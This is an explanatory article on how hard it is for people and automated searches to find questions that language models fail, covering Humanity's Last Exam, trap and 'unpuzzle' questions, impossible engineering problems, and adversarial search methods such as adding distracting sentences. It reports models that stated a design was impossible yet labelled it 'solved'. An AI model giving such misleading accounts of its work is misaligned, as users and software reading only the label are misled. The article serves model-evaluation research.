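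Not every attempt was a new idea either. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to change the question, for example by adding answer options. Someone who changed a question four times before models got it wrong may account for five of the 70,000 attempts. Some questions also passed partly by chance, since leading models available before the exam's release still answered a few percent of it correctly. The organisers attribute this partly to models giving different answers to the same question at different times.

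The experts had to defeat several models, which was harder than defeating one. For questions without answer options, every model had to fail, so each model must have failed at least as often as all of them failed together. The same experts would therefore have needed about 5.4 attempts or fewer against any single model. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser, since the models only had to do worse on average than random guessing.

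*Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, is by an economist who contributed a question. He found the models harder to stump than he expected because he was used to the weaker free versions. Often several models got a question wrong but at least one got it right, so he could not submit it. The models were also good at interpreting tables of statistical results, even when he made the tables unusually tricky.

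The exam's organisers excluded trick questions, straightforward calculations and anything that ordinary people could easily answer, which ruled out some easier ways to make models fail. For example, the economist's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials, which multiply $1^1 \times 2^2 \times 3^3$ and so on up to a given number. They found fairly small numbers for which all the models failed, but the reviewers decided that the question was too simple. The count of 5.4 attempts therefore measures how hard it was to find an acceptable expert question, and someone who only wanted a wrong answer might have found one sooner.

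### When the official answer is wrong

Any search that keeps only questions models fail will also collect questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to have failed. Suppose that a share $e$ of the questions people try have a wrong official answer and that these always appear to defeat the models. If the models fail on a share $f$ of the sound questions, the faulty share of all apparent failures is

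$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)f}.$$

If 5% of questions are faulty ($e$) and the model fails on 15% of the sound ones ($f$), about 19% of attempts succeed, as in Humanity's Last Exam, and 26% of the apparent failures are faulty questions. If better models fail on only 5% of sound questions, that share rises to 51%, even though the writers are no more careless. The three rounds of Adversarial NLI fit this pattern. Checkers did not confirm 38% of the apparent failures in round one, against the weakest model, and about 51% in rounds two and three.

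Expert questions are also much harder to check than sentences about a short passage. Phan and colleagues told reviewers they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Several groups have since looked for errors the reviewers missed.

Phan and colleagues' audit estimated that experts disagreed with the question or its official answer on 15.4% of the published exam, and on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research, and judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading. These figures may be compatible, because the audits used different procedures, and a question that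 one specialist disputes may be accepted after several discuss it.

The most extensive check covered all 2,500 questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Alibaba had outside experts examine each question, answer and explanation. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only repaired a formatting error or the faulty explanation of an otherwise sound question, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong official answers.

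One of the wrong answers was to a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having one model propose words and another accept or reject them. The question asked what share of the proposals the second model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because different computations on the hardware can produce slightly different numbers. In theory the answer is exactly 1, and a model that gave that answer would have been marked wrong.

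When Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or official answer of faulty questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. Its accuracy on all questions without images rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, a gain of 10 points. If the corrected questions account for all of the 10-point gain, they make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the questions without images. The corrections also removed about 15% of GPT-5.2's apparent failures on the questions without images. Both estimates leave out any faults among the uncertain questions. However, human experts made the final decisions with help from leading models' answers, so some corrections may favor the answers that models tend to give.

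These audits covered questions that had already passed review, so the share of faulty questions was probably higher among the 13,000 original submissions. If 15.4% of those submissions were faulty, experts needed 6.4 attempts for each sound question that models got wrong. If 26% were faulty, they needed 7.3, and if half were, about 11. The project therefore took roughly 6 to 11 attempts per sound question. People with advanced training made most of these attempts, and all attempts were subject to the exam's rules about what counted as a suitable question.

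### Is it getting harder?

In The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), an unnamed expert who wrote training tasks for OpenAI recalled that in 2024 he could come up with three to four linguistics tasks a week that o3 couldn't do. With GPT-5, released in summer 2025, he managed only one to two. At the midpoints of these ranges, each task took him a little over twice as long with GPT-5.

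The article doesn't give his working hours or the number of questions he tried. If he worked 40 hours a week, a task took him 10 to 13 hours with o3 and 20 to 40 hours with GPT-5, compared with a few minutes for the crowdworkers of 2019. But a task may have included writing a full solution and meeting the company's requirements. He may also have used up his best ideas on o3. One person's recollection about one subject supports a rise in effort but doesn't establish how large the rise is elsewhere.

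The results of Adversarial NLI and of Wallace and colleagues' experiment support his view about the direction of the change. When the model gets better and the task stays much the same, people need more attempts or more time.

The three large projects reported similar averages, with 5.7 tries for sentences, 5.25 for photographs and 5.4 for expert questions. This doesn't show that models were as easy to defeat in 2025 as in 2019, because the projects asked for very different work. Untrained workers in 2019 spent minutes on a small model that could do only one task. The contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were specialists who had to defeat several general-purpose chatbots at once, with questions that most people could not understand.

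The writers' pay and the rules for stopping also changed. A worker on a small fee has good reason to give up on a difficult photograph after three questions, while an academic hoping for $5,000 and co-authorship may return to the same problem for days. Averaging over attempts gives each attempt equal weight, however long it took. As models improved, organisers also recruited more capable writers and asked for harder questions. This can keep the success rate near one in five even if each attempt takes far more effort than before.

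The kind of question can matter more than the strength of the model. The linguistics expert found at most two suitable tasks a week for GPT-5, but in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 failed on most of the automatically written news questions that contained a false detail, even on the more lenient of the two measures. Finding a gap in a model's knowledge of linguistics may take an expert days, while someone free to choose any type of question may need only a couple of tries.

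## Which small changes to a question make models fail without any search?

Some kinds of question make models fail so often that anyone who knows how to write them can skip most of the trial and error. The failure rates below don't reflect the work it took to discover each kind.

### New numbers in a simple problem

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers. They tested each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts.

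GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, and encouraging it to think carefully did not remove the difference. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4 scored 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most other models scored below 40%, and some never gave a right answer. Even with GPT-4o, a person trying these versions at random would need about 2.4 attempts on average to get a failure. On the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was wrong, so majority voting would not have helped.

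To test whether the models lacked a basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues asked three easier control questions about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total. The answer is again the number of Alice's sisters plus one, so the model has to do the same sum and recognise that Alice is a girl. The other two were how many siblings Alice has and how many brothers her sister has. Models that scored near zero on the original problem did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared.

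Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same structure in each version. The controls rule out trouble with reading the numbers, adding them or understanding family relations. But none of them requires counting Alice among her brother's sisters, the step that makes the original tricky. Trouble with that step could explain low scores in general, but not why one pair of numbers is so much easier than another.

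Changing the name seems to matter less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right nearly every time on the original problem, even when Bob replaced Alice, but it did badly on a version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. When they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the one with two people, which showed that leakage could produce this pattern. It is less clear whether this happened to Claude, because it came out only about a month after the problem became public.

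The researchers also tested models with thinking mode, using a version of the question about male and female friends that was less likely to have leaked. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 53%. Both did far better than the largest models without thinking mode, but their scores differed widely between versions. A smaller model trained on the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model scored 0.3%, although it solved 94% of a well-known set of competition math problems. Two other OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% across this version and two harder ones. Thinking mode reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. The newest models in the study date from mid-2025.

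### A famous puzzle made easy

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, because two of the groups would have to be empty at once, and the difference between their sizes would then be zero. Each meeting changes the difference between any two groups by zero or three, and the differences start at two and four, which are not multiples of three.

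With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle becomes trivial. Each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles easy in this way with as few edits as possible, and called the results "unpuzzles". All ten models they compared did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Seven of them were:

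| Model | Thinking mode | Right on original puzzles | Right on easy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | On | 88% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 94% | 63% |
| o1 | On | 87% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 88% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | None | 75% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 79% | 18% |

At these rates, a failure takes about four attempts with o3 and slightly more than one with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The true numbers of attempts are somewhat higher, because the puzzle writers had instructions to try again if large models did not fail. The newest models tested, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025.

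Malek and colleagues suggest that the models recall the solution to the famous puzzle. To check this, they searched the answers for steps and assumptions that belonged to the original. They found some in 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36 wrong answers, and 20 of those were nearly identical to the original solution. Correct answers can contain them too. On the chameleon question, o1 worked through the proof for the original puzzle, found that the contradiction no longer arose and answered "yes", without mentioning that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair up.

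In a second test, Malek and colleagues disguised the easy versions of 64 puzzles with short answers. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams met, both switched to the third team. The logic is the same, but the wording no longer resembles the famous puzzle. All nine models in this test scored higher on the disguised versions, with gains ranging from 5 points for o3 to 19 for GPT-4o.

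Recall of the original therefore seems to cause some of the failures, but disguising the puzzles raised o1's accuracy only from 50% to 59%, which left about four fifths of its errors. The models may still recall the original solution when they see a disguised puzzle, or they may make other mistakes on these questions. On this smaller set, the penalty for easy versions had disappeared for o3, which got 75% of them and 73% of the originals right.

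Making an easy task longer can also produce failures without a search. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four sets of true-or-false values makes a logical formula true. When the formulas had at most four levels of nesting, o1 was right at least 98% of the time. With up to twelve levels, its accuracy fell to between 35% and 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. Each step is as simple as before, but the small chances of error add up. People would also find the long formulas tedious, so this is a weaker example of a simple question that models get wrong.

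### A requirement nobody states

A user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The company Opper AI later asked 53 models the same question, and according to Tang most made the same mistake.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions:

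| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 6 |
| Adviser, with a four-step reasoning scheme | 17 |
| Adviser, with the scheme and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 |

The scheme told the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. With the scheme alone, the model described the task in terms of the car in all 17 successes and in terms of the person in the three failures. Jo concludes that the short distance leads the model straight to "walk" unless it first writes down the goal. In about 70% of the wrong answers, the model considered only distance. In roughly 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

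The model had the relevant knowledge. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model without instructions corrected itself 95% of the time, though that question gives away most of the answer. Whether naming the goal helped is less certain, because Jo did not test a plain instruction to reason step by step. Any reasoning before the answer might have worked as well.

The experiment also tested only one question on one model. The model failed all 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

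In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the four-step scheme. It scored only 0 and 6 out of 20 when the same scheme was part of the long instructions for an interview-coaching app. These instructions included a directive to lead with specifics, which probably made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. In one test, it recommended walking, worked through the four steps, then told the user to drive. Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without instructions, so the follow-up doesn't show whether it still fails without them.

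Thinking mode was off throughout the follow-up. Jo set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and doing so disables thinking mode in Sonnet 4.6. The first study used the same temperature, so thinking mode was probably off there too, but Jo doesn't confirm this.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail the car wash question are typically smaller or have thinking mode off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the question no longer works because models have learned it from the internet, but neither gives measurements.

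### A hundred questions with traps

Tang's BrainBench offers a small check on Hay's claim, since five of its 100 questions rely on the same kind of unstated requirement. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to say whether to walk or sail there. Claude Opus 4.6 got 73% of its answers to these five questions right with thinking mode off and 67% with it on, while GPT-5.4 improved by 13 points with it on. Each model answered each question three times, for 15 answers in total, so Claude got one fewer right with thinking mode on and GPT-5.4 got two more. These differences are far too small to show whether thinking mode helps on such questions, but the results do show that a leading model can still fail them with thinking mode on.

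The other 95 questions cover 19 more traps, with five questions each. In one question, the user's internet connection is down, and the model has to say whether to search online for a solution or call the provider. Tang tested eight models, counting the thinking modes of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as separate models. Based on their overall error rates, it takes about five attempts to get an apparent failure from Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode, the most accurate model, and fewer than two from GPT-4o.

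Tang chose the traps from reported failures and exploratory testing, so they target known weaknesses. But Tang doesn't describe dropping questions that models answered correctly. All eight models answered the same ten questions correctly in every run, and all eight failed three others in every run. One category, in which the direct action defeats its own purpose, includes questions from both groups. So knowing the type of trap isn't enough to predict a failure, and someone using one of these recipes may still need a few tries.

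The three questions that every model failed may reveal a weakness the models share, or their official answers may be wrong. Tang did not test people on these questions, so the results don't show which. The questions are meant to be trivial for people, but not everyone asked about the car wash chooses to drive. The newest models in the test date from early 2026.

### Problems with no possible answer

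GPT-5 failed on most of the news questions that contained a false detail. A model has to find the right facts to reject such a question. Yang and Wang (2026) instead used engineering problems in which a model can tell by calculation that the request is impossible (*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*).

One type of problem is about a steel beam that collapses under too much load, and the other is about a turbine disk that bursts if it spins too fast. Two independent programs calculated the limit for each design. Yang and Wang then set the beam's load 0.3% to 30% above or below its limit, and the disk's speed 0.3% to 6% above or below its limit. They call the impossible and solvable problems "twins", although each is a separate random design from the same generator.

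The models had to calculate several quantities and label the reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing warned them that some problems were impossible. Yang and Wang ran all 12 models at the "high" effort setting, and the count of output included the models' reasoning, so these failures did not come from switching thinking mode off. Seven of the models gave these results:

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) |
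|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |

None of these seven models rejected a solvable design. Yang and Wang counted missing replies as failures to reject, which makes the two Gemini models look worse than they were. Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for 15 of the impossible beams and accepted only two.

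Someone who knows this recipe needs about one attempt with beams, or two with disks, to make Claude Opus 5 fail. The recipe never worked on Claude Opus 5.5, which rejected all 70 impossible designs, including a further set with margins as small as 0.01%. This puts its failure rate on such problems below about 4% with 95% confidence. More reasoning did not keep the weaker models from failing, as a typical reply from Opus 5 was more than three times as long as one from Opus 5.5.

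Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either. In separate questions that asked only for the load limit, every model's median error was at most 0.014%, yet Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse. In one case the limit was 1.701 times the reference load and the stated load was 2.211 times. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but still labelled the problem "solved" and gave a value for the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, which has no valid value in this case. The other three quantities requested did have valid values.

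A person reading that reply would see the warning, but software that reads only the label would miss it. The same three models accepted 74 impossible designs between them. In 27 of those replies, the model stated the violation or gave a limit below the stated load or speed. Another 29 fit a changed problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at the middle support. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

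Some of the beam problems didn't say whether the weaker or the stronger of two sections determines the strength at the middle support. Engineers use the weaker one, but using the stronger one makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams solvable. Yang and Wang therefore tested both the original text and a clarified version. Opus 5 rejected none of the impossible beams with the original text and five with the clarified one. It still accepted the other 15, even though it stated in 13 of those replies that the load was too high. Unclear wording therefore accounts for only a minority of these failures.

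Changing the instructions had a larger effect. In one experiment, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams with the ordinary instructions, 10 when told to decline if any quantity had no valid value, and 14 when it could label each quantity separately. On new designs, labelling each quantity separately did not consistently help.

Yang and Wang also tried a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer, took away nine for a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. With this rule, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks and no solvable ones. But under the same rule the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 solvable beams, so for some models the rule mainly makes them decline more questions.

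### Which explanation fits?

Models fail some altered puzzles because they recall a familiar answer, as the disguised versions show. Recall explains the car wash failures less well, because that question has no famous original with the answer "walk". Jo and Tang attribute these failures to a prominent detail, the short distance, which usually does make walking the sensible choice. The two explanations overlap, since a habit learned from many ordinary questions about short distances is also a kind of recall. The habit is not tied to English wording, as average accuracy changed little, from 66.6% to 64.0%, when Tang translated BrainBench into Chinese.

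Jo kept the distance fixed, so the experiment did not directly test how this prominent detail affects the answers. A direct test would remove or change the distance and leave the rest of the question alone. The comparison between instructions shows only that supplying the relevant facts helped much less than having the model write out its reasoning first.

The sibling problem fits neither explanation well. Changing three brothers to four introduces no familiar answer for the model to recall and no misleading detail, yet a change like this could take GPT-4 from almost always right to almost always wrong.

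Yang and Wang tested separately whether models can recognize impossible problems and whether they reject them. They gave Opus 5 another 40 impossible designs and told it to decline if any quantity had no valid value. It accepted 21. When they asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it answered correctly for all 40, and for 40 solvable designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of 20 impossible beams when asked for full answers, and none when asked only whether the beam could reach the load.

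This is the clearest separation in any of these studies, because the same model dealt with the same design in both ways. However, the direct question also points the model to the relevant limit, much as Jo's follow-up question pointed to the car. Some of the improvement could therefore come from noticing the limit rather than from being more willing to reject the design. Opus 5's full answers mostly rule this out, because in 15 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible design, it had already stated the violation or written down a limit below the stated load or speed. Gemini's replies never gave the limit, so it may have failed either because it didn't notice the limit or because it was less willing to reject the design.

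It is harder to explain why a model would note the violation and still label the problem "solved". The model may avoid rejecting the whole problem because that would also discard the quantities that have valid answers. If so, Opus 5 should have rejected fewer impossible beams when the problem had more of these other valid answers. When Yang and Wang tested this, Opus 5 instead rejected more, going from 14 of 20 with no other valid answers to 18 of 20 with three.

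## How much searching do automated methods need to find failures?

An automated search replaces the human question writer with software, usually another language model. The software writes a question, checks that it is valid, puts it to the target (the model under test) and judges the answer. It keeps the question if the answer is wrong. Otherwise, it revises the question, often using the target's answer as a guide, and tries again.

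When language models do all of this work, each pass through the loop takes at least four calls, one each to write, check, answer and judge. The answering call can use the most compute, because a target in thinking mode may write several pages before it answers.

The loop ends when the judge reports an error, which can happen because the target failed, the question was faulty, or the judge was mistaken. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of spoiling the question in a way that the validity check misses, the chance of a spoiled question after 20 rewrites is 18%. The risk is higher with strong targets because they go through more rewrites before the loop ends.

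### Hiding an impossible task among numbers

A worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres in an open funnel. Each load can be at most 8 kilograms, and each trip costs 8 yuan. How many trips will it take, and what will they cost in total? The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run out of the funnel.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, used an automated search to build SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions that, like the car wash question, draw attention to numbers and away from a basic requirement. In some, a tool lacks a property it needs, like the funnel, or cannot work in its surroundings, like a lighter under water. In others, something would have to happen in the wrong order, such as studying next week to raise last week's exam score, or someone offers a substitute that nobody accepts, such as game tokens at a supermarket.

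Experts wrote the first examples, or seeds. A language model produced more seeds from them, and software removed near-duplicates. Three language-model checkers then examined each candidate question. The first checked that the task was still impossible. The second checked that the trap would remain if the numbers were removed, and that nobody could answer the question without dealing with the trap. The third rated how natural the question sounded.

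A solver then tried to answer the question. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as the solver, and Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers. If the solver attempted the impossible task and the question sounded natural, the question went forward. If the question sounded awkward, a model rewrote it. If the solver detected the trap and declined the task, the same model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. After every rewrite, a check confirmed that the impossible task and the numbers were still there.

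Questions that went forward had to produce the original kind of failure in most of five further trials. This guards well against chance errors, because a question that the solver fails only 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance of producing at least three failures in five trials. Wu and colleagues then kept at most five questions per seed, so the final set comes from at least 229 seeds.

The paper doesn't report how many candidates were tried for each question kept, so we can't calculate attempts per failure. The first trial and five repeats imply at least six solver calls per kept question, or 6,870 for the whole set, and as many judge calls. The rejected candidates and the checks add an unknown number of calls.

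The researchers then tested 12 models on the finished set. A model passed only if it recognised that the task was impossible and declined to carry it out. Six of the models gave these results:

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed the trap early but complied | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49% |
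| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 67% |

Most answers in the last column missed the trap or noticed it late. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result of the 12 models, and eight of them avoided the trap less than 30% of the time. Someone who picks questions from the finished set needs about two attempts to make Claude Opus 4.7 fail, but only because the search has already found questions that tend to cause failures.

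The ranking depends on whether a response that gives a warning and then a full plan counts as a failure. If an early warning is enough to pass, Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate falls from 45% to 32% and GLM-5.1's falls from 73% to 29%, which puts GLM-5.1 slightly ahead.

The search also introduced a selection effect by keeping questions that had defeated whichever of the four solvers was being tested. This probably lowered the solvers' scores relative to those of the other eight models. Claude Opus 4.7 could still avoid more than half of the traps because each question had to defeat only one solver. Despite the selection, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than their predecessors, which had not been solvers.

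All 12 models failed on the same 207 questions, or 18% of the set. If the models failed independently, the expected number would be about 16. The models may share a weakness, or some of the questions may be faulty. Experts wrote the original seeds, but language models checked the finished questions, and the study includes no human baseline that could show which explanation is right.

Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. It includes questions about plans few people would make, such as carrying sand in a funnel.

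### Did the models know better?

To find out whether the models lacked common sense or failed to apply it, Wu and colleagues revisited answers in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was realistic. Each model correctly rejected the claim in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the way the task is presented suppresses knowledge the models have.

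However, the models had already noticed the trap in all of these answers, so it was fairly clear that they had the knowledge. Such answers make up less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, and the follow-up does not show whether the model had the relevant knowledge in the rest.

A general instruction to check whether the task is possible also helped, raising GLM-5.1's success rate from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13% to 43%. But every SaliTrap task is impossible, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%, and the test cannot show whether a model also rejects solvable tasks. Yang and Wang's engineering test included solvable problems, and a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers made one small model reject most of the solvable beam problems.

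Models also avoided fewer traps of each of the four types when a question contained more irrelevant numbers. The numbers may be the cause, but questions with more of them may also differ in other ways, such as length. Adding numbers to the same question one at a time would better isolate their effect.

### Learning from the target's reasoning

The SaliTrap search revises one question until it makes the target fail. A search can also look for a pattern in the target's past errors and write new questions to exploit it. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) first gave the target an existing set of questions. They then showed a second model a selection of these questions with the target's answers and written reasoning, and told it which answers were right. The second model proposed a weakness and wrote a new question to test for it.

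In one case, GPT-4o mini was both questioner and target. It asked about the shape of a falling raindrop, and the options included a teardrop, which is the popular belief, and a hamburger bun, which is closer to the truth. The software kept questions that the target got wrong, that a judge model accepted, and that differed enough from one another. It then grouped them to describe the target's weaknesses.

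Access to the target's reasoning led to harder questions about legal contracts, but generally not about common misconceptions or politeness. This may be because contract questions take several steps, so the written reasoning shows where the target went wrong. When the target has learned a myth, its reasoning shows little beyond the wrong answer.

A contract question that a model invents may have a wrong official answer. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem in a test of forecasting by checking whether the target's forecasts were consistent with each other. For two events $A$ and $B$, the laws of probability require

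$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B),$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance of $B$ if $A$ happens. If a model gives $A$ a 50% chance, $B$ a 40% chance if $A$ happens, and both together a 40% chance, at least one forecast must be wrong, because the first two imply 20% for both. Nobody has to wait for the events or know the true chances.

Each set of forecasts received an inconsistency score, which is zero for perfect agreement and about 0.34 for this example. The search began with the 10 worst results from 100 existing questions. It continued until it had 30 new questions with scores above 0.30, then generated 30 more like them. The target made five forecasts for each question to reduce the effect of chance.

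The choice of question writer made a large difference. With GPT-4o as the target, questions by Llama-3.1-70B had an average score of 0.33, and those by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.62. With Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the averages were 0.37 and 0.71. A low failure count from an automated search may therefore mean that the question writer was weak. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer targets may be more consistent, but newer question writers are also stronger.

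### An irrelevant sentence

Searching against a model that is expensive to query is often impractical. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched against a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the questions it got wrong on DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. They instructed GPT-4o to add text before or after a math problem without changing the problem. A critic model checked that the meaning hadn't changed, and a judge model compared V3's answer with the known solution.

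| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Math problems at the start | 2,000 |
| Solved by V3 in their original form | 1,618 |
| Changed versions that V3 got wrong, after up to 20 rounds each | 574 |
| Changed versions that R1 also got wrong | 114 |
| Same meaning as the original, according to people | about 68 |
| R1's answer also wrong, according to people | about 55 |

The last two rows are calculated from percentages that Rajeev and colleagues report. People rejected about 40% of R1's 114 apparent failures because the added text had changed the problem. In about a fifth of the rest, R1's answer matched the human solution, so the judge had been wrong. That left only 48% of the apparent failures as real, even though a critic model had checked the questions.

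The 1,044 problems on which the search failed would have used all 20 rounds, and the 574 successes took between one and 20 rounds each. The search therefore took an estimated 21,000 to 32,000 rounds on V3, or roughly 400 to 600 for each verified failure of R1. It saved money by asking R1 only about 10 questions per verified failure.

Some of V3's 574 errors may not be caused by the added text. If a model gets a problem wrong by chance 2% of the time, it has a 33% chance of making at least one error in 20 tries. The search succeeded on a similar share of the problems, 35%. Asking each unchanged problem 20 times would show how many errors come from repetition alone.

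From the successful questions, the researchers picked three sentences that could follow any math problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added these to 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often each sentence led to errors, compared with the unchanged problems:

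| Added sentence | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues state in their abstract that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of an error. In these results, however, it did not change R1's error rate and raised the smaller model's by about a quarter.

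Irrelevant text caused failures in older models too. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) identified which words made a question-answering model choose a particular operation, such as taking the last or smallest item, and then added empty phrases containing those words. Four such phrases together cut the model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made of words with little influence on the model cut it only to 27.1%, so knowing how the model worked reduced the searching needed.

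### How the worst case grows with the number of queries

Trying more phrases finds more failures, but the gains can shrink quickly. In the 2018 experiment, the first two phrases cut accuracy to 5.6%, and the other two lowered it by another 2.3 percentage points.

A fair comparison also has to test the unchanged problem as many times as the altered one. R1's error rate was 1.5% on unchanged problems and 4.5% when a failure with any of the three sentences counted. But if 1.5% is the chance of an error in a single run, three independent runs of the unchanged problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the measured rate with the three sentences combined was 8.0%.

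In practice, chance errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so three plain runs would probably find somewhat fewer failures than this. The savings advice and the "around 175" question may therefore have a real effect, but the tripled error rate is weak evidence of it, especially since 4.5% of 225 problems is only about 10.

More queries can also find worse questions, meaning ones on which the target fails more reliably. As before, let $f(q)$ be the chance that the model fails on question $q$, and let $G(x)$ be the share of questions for which $f(q)$ is at least $x$. If a search draws $n$ questions at random, the chance that none of them reaches $x$ is

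$$(1-G(x))^n.$$

The worst question found will therefore usually be near the level where $G(x) = 1/n$, since a search of $n$ questions finds, on average, one at or above that level.

Suppose a model fails at least 1% of the time on one question in 100, at least 10% of the time on one in 1,000, and every time on one in 10,000. Typically, the worst question in a search of 100 will make the model fail about 1% of the time, and the worst in a search of 10,000 will make it fail every time. Yet if the same pattern holds down to a failure rate of 0.01%, the model's average failure rate across all questions is only about 0.1%.

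How fast the worst case grows depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the part with the highest failure rates. If $G(x) = (a/x)^k$ for some constants $a$ and $k$, the worst question found has a failure rate of about

$$a \, n^{1/k},$$

until it reaches 100%. With $k=1$, as in the example, ten times as many questions make the worst one ten times as bad. With $k=2$, they make it only about three times as bad.

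Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, lets researchers estimate rare, extreme values from a limited test. For many distributions, the values above a high threshold follow one of a small family of curves. A researcher can measure failure rates on 1,000 questions, fit such a curve to the 50 highest rates, and predict the highest rate among 100,000 questions.

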